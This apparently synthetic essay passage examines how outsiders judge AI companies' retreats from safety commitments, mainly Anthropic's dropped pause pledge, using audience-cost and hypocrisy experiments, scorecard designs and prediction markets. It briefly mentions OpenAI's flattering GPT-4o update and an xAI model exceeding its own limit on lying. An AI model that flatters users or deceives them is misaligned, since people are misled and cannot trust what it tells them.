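In the four testable cases, internal evidence either supported the critical interpretation or showed that outsiders had judged the companies too favorably. It also revealed decisions that no public reversal could have shown, such as Meta's rejection of parental controls and OpenAI's refusal to give its safety team more chips.

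Although all four cases support a cynical view of companies, they can't show how often that view is correct, because journalists and lawyers investigate companies when something has gone wrong. Suppose managers receive 100 serious warnings, heed 80 and overrule 20. If one in five overruled warnings leads to a scandal that exposes internal records, and one in 100 heeded warnings does, outsiders will see about five cases. More than 80 percent of those cases will show managers overruling their staff, even though managers heeded 80 percent of the warnings.

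The cases concern flattery, teenagers' safety and the division of computing power. None shows managers deciding whether to pause a model they believed could cause a catastrophe, so the cases aren't evidence for or against Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would achieve little. Turley's "Code Orange" message discussed rivals, but his colleagues said the concern was how many people used ChatGPT each day.

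## How observers judge and predict reversals

Most people judge an AI company's reversals from a headline, an apology or a broken promise, without seeing its internal records. Researchers have tested such reactions in experiments, mostly with stories about presidents and private individuals. The results help estimate the penalty a company faces for breaking a promise, which affects how much a broken promise reveals about its priorities.

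### Backing down from threats

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the support a leader loses at home by making a threat abroad and then backing down. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) measured these costs with survey experiments. Participants read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbor. In one version, the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to send troops but didn't send them. The United States didn't use force in either version, so any difference in approval comes from the empty threat. Approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president made the threat, and 72 percent of participants explained their disapproval by saying that the president had said one thing and done another.

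In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,226 people recruited online. They added a scenario in which a president promised to stay out and then used force. They also told some participants that new information had prompted the change and that military experts agreed with it.

| What the president did | Approval with no reason given | Approval with new information | Approval of a president who reached the same outcome consistently |
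|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 65% | 51% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 51% | 53% |

When the president gave no reason, approval fell 22 points for the empty threat and 12 points for the broken promise to stay out. Citing new information almost eliminated the penalty for the broken promise and turned the penalty for the empty threat into a 14-point gain. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had found a similar pattern in 2012. Levy and colleagues report that 39 percent of participants in that experiment approved of a president who backed down because of new information, compared with 33 percent for one who never got involved, but chance could explain the difference. Party loyalty matters less than one might expect. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) reports that even Democrats accepted Donald Trump's explanation that backing down was in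 America's interest.

AI companies give reasons for most of their reversals, so these results suggest that the penalty for a broken promise is often small. But participants were told as a fact that the president had new information. When Anthropic explains that its thresholds turned out to be hard to measure, readers mostly have to take its word for it. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the new information and the experts' agreement separately and found that each reduced the penalty on its own. A company should therefore face a smaller penalty when outside experts confirm its reasons than when it only asserts them.

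The wording of a promise may matter too. Levy and colleagues suggest that people punished the empty threat more because the president had specified what would trigger it, whereas they could read a promise to stay out as temporary. People may likewise punish a company more for backing out if it specified exactly when it would pause than if it promised only to be responsible.

Outside experiments, audiences seem to punish leaders much less for backing down. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. This may be partly because leaders who expect a heavy penalty don't make empty threats, a problem that *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) describes. Clark's *Trade Rage* found that Americans disapproved of a president who threatened to raise tariffs but generally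 supported backing down, apparently because they didn't want to pay the costs.

An AI company's customers are in a similar position, because a pause would deprive them of better models. Anthropic's annual revenue rate grew more than fivefold in the eight months after it dropped its pause commitment. Revenue might have grown faster if the company had kept the commitment, but there is no sign that it lost much business. The people who turned against the company were mainly safety researchers, a group it needs to recruit from. How much a company suffers for weakening a safety policy may therefore depend less on public opinion than on how badly it needs the few people who read such policies closely.

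### Why hypocrisy makes people angrier

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people resent hypocrites for giving a false impression of their own conduct. In the first of its five studies, 619 participants read stories about misconduct, such as cheating on an exam, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. Participants thought better of characters who condemned the misconduct, as long as they didn't know how those characters behaved.

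In the third study, the characters went on to do things such as downloading music illegally. The 451 participants gave an average rating of 44.8 to characters who had said nothing about the behavior beforehand, 36.2 to those who had falsely denied it and 32.1 to those who had condemned it. The gap between liars and hypocrites may not be reliable, since it shrank to 1.5 points in a replication with 338 people, a difference that chance could explain. Both groups were still rated much lower than the characters who had said nothing.

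In the fourth study, participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned the behavior but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves, no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. In the fifth study, admitting to an unrelated misdeed didn't help. Jordan and colleagues conclude that a confession helps only if it corrects the false impression that the condemnation creates.

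If people judge companies in the same way, their anger at a dropped promise largely reflects how much they had believed it. In experiments, consumers thought a company more hypocritical when it stated its values before the conflicting conduct rather than after, and companies with more credibility suffered more. Anthropic's critics may therefore have been angrier in February 2026 than they would have been if a company with a worse reputation had made the same decision. Their anger is good evidence that Anthropic had persuaded people, but it is weak evidence of how the company weighs safety against revenue.

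Being open about exceptions can also backfire. Across six studies with 3,545 participants, *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* found that people who said lying is sometimes acceptable, and behaved accordingly, fared worse than hypocrites who took an absolute stance against it. These speakers had lowered the standard itself, unlike the honest hypocrites in the earlier experiments, who kept a strict standard and admitted falling short of it. This could help explain why OpenAI's escape clause drew more criticism than the similar one in Anthropic's footnote, though the footnote was also harder to find. If audiences react this way, a company gains by publishing a firmer promise than it expects to keep.

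### Common misreadings

Even observers who aren't angry can misread a reversal, most easily by inferring its cause from its timing. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, by Duffy and Eadicicco for CNN, covered both the new RSP and the Pentagon's ultimatum over military uses of Claude. The headline placed the change "in the middle of" that fight, so a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had given in, although a source told the reporters that the two were unrelated. The order of events is also unclear, because the article dates the ultimatum to the day of Anthropic's announcement in one passage and to the day before in another.

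The source was anonymous and may have had a reason to protect Anthropic. The staff discussions of the new policy are better evidence because they began more than a year before the ultimatum. Coincidences are also common at companies that are constantly in the news. If a company has a public dispute in one week out of four, about a quarter of its policy changes will fall in such a week by chance.

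Observers also confuse a change in a policy's text with a change in what the company does. Duffy and Eadicicco wrote that Anthropic was adopting a nonbinding framework instead of guardrails that constrained its development. That fairly describes the change to the general promise to pause. But no model had ever triggered a pause, and Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, so the announcement didn't change how well its existing models were protected. It affected what the company might do with later models. The opposite mistake is to assume that a company follows a rule because it is still on the company's website. xAI released a model that exceeded its limit on lying when that limit was a week old and still in force.

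Lists of broken promises can also mislead, because nobody can calculate from them how often companies break their commitments. Gallagher describes cases at four companies and concludes that a safety commitment seems to "give way" when it conflicts with a launch. The cases come from the Midas Project's record of policy changes and violations, which isn't meant to cover promises companies kept. Anthropic's adoption of stricter safeguards in May 2025 is therefore missing, and so is Mistral's failure to publish the framework it had promised. The pattern may be real, but the many small changes that companies don't identify make its true rate even harder to estimate.

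A company's employees can contradict each other without any of them lying, but critics sometimes treat a company as if it were one person. Karnofsky was already pushing to replace Anthropic's policy when the company reissued it as a public commitment, and other employees had described it to Habryka as binding. One person who did all this would obviously seem to be lying. At a company with thousands of staff, it is more likely that people disagreed or that many of them didn't know about the planned rewrite. Habryka did distinguish between employees when he told Karnofsky that, unlike other employees, he had been clear and consistent in his comments.

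Anthropic is still responsible for impressions that it benefited from and didn't correct. But internal disagreement matters when predicting what the company will do. The views of the few people who draft and approve the next policy are a better guide than the sincerity of the employees who describe the current one.

An apology also doesn't prove that a company's priorities have changed. After OpenAI admitted its mistake with the flattering GPT-4o update, it released a less flattering model. But it still cared about growth, and within months managers had set a target for increasing daily use. Anthropic made a narrower change when it apologized over Fable 5, making the limits visible but keeping them. Both companies apologized after users had complained, whereas the honest hypocrites in the experiments admitted their failings before anyone caught them.

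### Scoring promises or conduct

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, objected to a proposed "wall of shame" for AI companies that retreat from their commitments because he thought it would discourage companies from making clear promises. He thought a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that never makes any.

Suppose, for example, that a watchdog considers five safety practices important and compares three companies:

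| Company | Practices promised | Promises kept | Promises broken | Practices followed without a promise | Total practices followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A public list of companies that broke their promises would name only company A, although it follows the most practices. Company A could avoid being listed by making no promises, but that wouldn't make anyone safer. A rating based on the share of promises kept would rank company B first, at 100 percent, although it follows the fewest practices.

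The person who had proposed the wall of shame then suggested a different design: a table with a row for everything that AI companies should do. A company would get a black cell if it hadn't promised to do something, orange if it had promised, and green if it was doing it. A promise would always count as better than silence. Stein-Perlman called this progress but doubted that promises deserved so much attention. He argued that nearly all of them were too vague and that statements about the future are easy to make, so it was more important to look at other things.

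If watchdogs score conduct whether or not a company promised it, companies no longer lose points for making promises. But somebody has to choose which practices to score, and companies will dispute the choice, as Mistral did when it complained that the AI Safety Index penalizes open models. Outsiders also can't observe many of the most important practices, such as how well a company protects its model weights. And a conduct score alone wouldn't show that company A broke two of its five promises, which a regulator would want to know before relying on a sixth. The simplest solution is to publish one score for conduct and another for keeping promises, along with the number of promises the second score is based on.

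California's law gives companies the same incentive to promise little, because it penalizes them for violating frameworks they write themselves. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant with its legal framework, because the company designed that document to be easy to satisfy. In financial auditing, by contrast, an independent board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would define the results it wants and license competing private bodies to write the technical standards.

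The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher also cites, thinks the freedom California leaves to companies is an advantage, because AI is changing too fast for policymakers to decide which standards are best. His reasoning also applies to scorecards, since a fixed list of practices could soon reward companies for outdated precautions and penalize a company that had replaced them with better ones.

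### Forecasts that the promises would fail

Some critics see Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as confirming an earlier prediction. Gallagher credits Hermle and Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They were right about the direction, and Anthropic's emphasis on competition fits their explanation fairly well. But they gave no date or probability, and they didn't specify how inconvenient a policy would have to become. Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards in May 2025 even though they took work from many teams. That could count against the forecast, or the safeguards may not have been inconvenient enough. Karnofsky also needed a year to get the policy changed, which fits poorly with the word "easily".

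Hermle and Leicht made broader claims that are harder to score. They expected leading AI companies to oppose outside regulation or shape it in their own favor. Anthropic's endorsement of California's law is evidence against outright opposition, but almost any company that comments on a bill could be described as shaping it in its own favor. They also argued that only companies that maximize profit can stay at the frontier. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is evidence against that claim, but it isn't conclusive, because the refusal may have helped the company recruit.

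In February 2024, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company made a less famous forecast that was more precise about timing. The researcher told a journalist that voluntary governance works only until companies get close to human-level AI, when competition takes over. The journalist published the remark in May 2025, nine months before Anthropic changed its policy. As the forecast suggested, Anthropic's leaders made the change when they saw a reasonable chance of reaching much more dangerous capabilities within two years. But "close to human-level" is vague enough that the researcher could have claimed to be right if the change had come at any point over several years.

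Supporters of the policies also expected trouble. In his 2024 essay on if-then commitments, Karnofsky warned that responsible companies might keep their promises while irresponsible ones rushed ahead, and suggested escape clauses as a partial solution. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he asks readers to treat the policies as "works in progress rather than sacred cows", and he has since said he always expected them to change fundamentally. He didn't publish that expectation in a form that anyone can now score. But if a main designer of the policy and its harshest critics all expected major changes, the fact that it changed doesn't show which of them understood the company's motives.

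Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, claimed vindication more directly. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that he had never had the faintest confidence in the RSP and asked people to notice how often his cynicism proves right. One reader of Mowshowitz's post was willing, but first wanted to see where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance. Without a dated statement, people can't tell whether someone predicted a reversal or only remembers being skeptical.

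Yudkowsky also asked people to count only final outcomes, and not to treat a new promise or a hopeful sign as evidence against him. It is reasonable not to credit a company for promises it hasn't yet had to keep. But a forecast with no deadline can come true at any time and never clearly fail, so its success shows little about the forecaster's judgment. If a company had a 20 percent chance of seriously weakening its policy each year, a prediction that it would eventually do so would have a 67 percent chance of coming true within five years and an 89 percent chance within ten.

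Some early critics avoided this problem by objecting to the policies' wording instead of predicting what would happen. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* proposed renaming them "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and stating at the start what each one was and wasn't. People who saw the policies as voluntary would have been less surprised in 2026, whatever they thought of Anthropic's motives.

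### What the forecasting questions measured

In 2023, Hubinger saw a reasonable chance that the policy's security requirements would lead Anthropic to pause scaling, and he suggested a prediction market on it. Someone then opened one on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, asking whether the requirements would hold Anthropic back for a month or more. The market's probability was 21 percent at one point and 11 percent later.

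Traders may have set these low prices because they expected Anthropic to have the required security ready in time, not because they expected it to break its promise to pause. The company did introduce stricter security in May 2025. Distrust of Anthropic and confidence in its engineers could have produced the same price. Asking traders two separate questions would have distinguished these views: whether Anthropic would meet the security standard before it needed to, and whether it would pause if it didn't.

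The market's outcome also depended on the cause of a delay, which outsiders can rarely verify. Anthropic delayed training in November 2026 partly to improve security, but it had already dropped the pause commitment, so the delay was not a result of the 2023 requirements. An observer interested in whether Anthropic would ever slow down for security would call this a success for Hubinger's side, but the wording of the question favors "no".

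Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* was easier to judge. For a "yes", one of the three companies had to announce before 1 January 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons, however briefly. The deadline passed without such a pause, and Anthropic announced its delay eleven months later. Forecasters who said "no" were right about the date, but many could have been wrong about how Anthropic would behave under somewhat different conditions.

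Even a question about a public announcement can be hard to resolve if the company's own terms are unclear. *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* became ambiguous when Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without concluding that the model required them. One participant proposed resolving the question as "yes", and another objected that Anthropic had specifically avoided saying the model was ASL-3. An auditor would face the same ambiguity in deciding whether the company had kept a promise tied to that level.

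None of the successful predictions that critics cite combined a named company, a deadline and a probability. They deserve some credit for getting the direction right, and they were more accurate than the impression Anthropic's staff had given. They are much weaker evidence that the company cares only about profit, because people with quite different theories also expected the policy to change.

The expectations that followed the change have the same weakness. Mowshowitz reported that many people now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans". By the rough estimate given earlier, the November delay might cost about 2 percent of annual revenue. Anthropic's defenders can cite that as a refutation, but critics can reply that the expense is minor. If someone had predicted in March that Anthropic would not delay a major training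 run by a month or more for safety reasons before 2027, the announcement would have proved them wrong.
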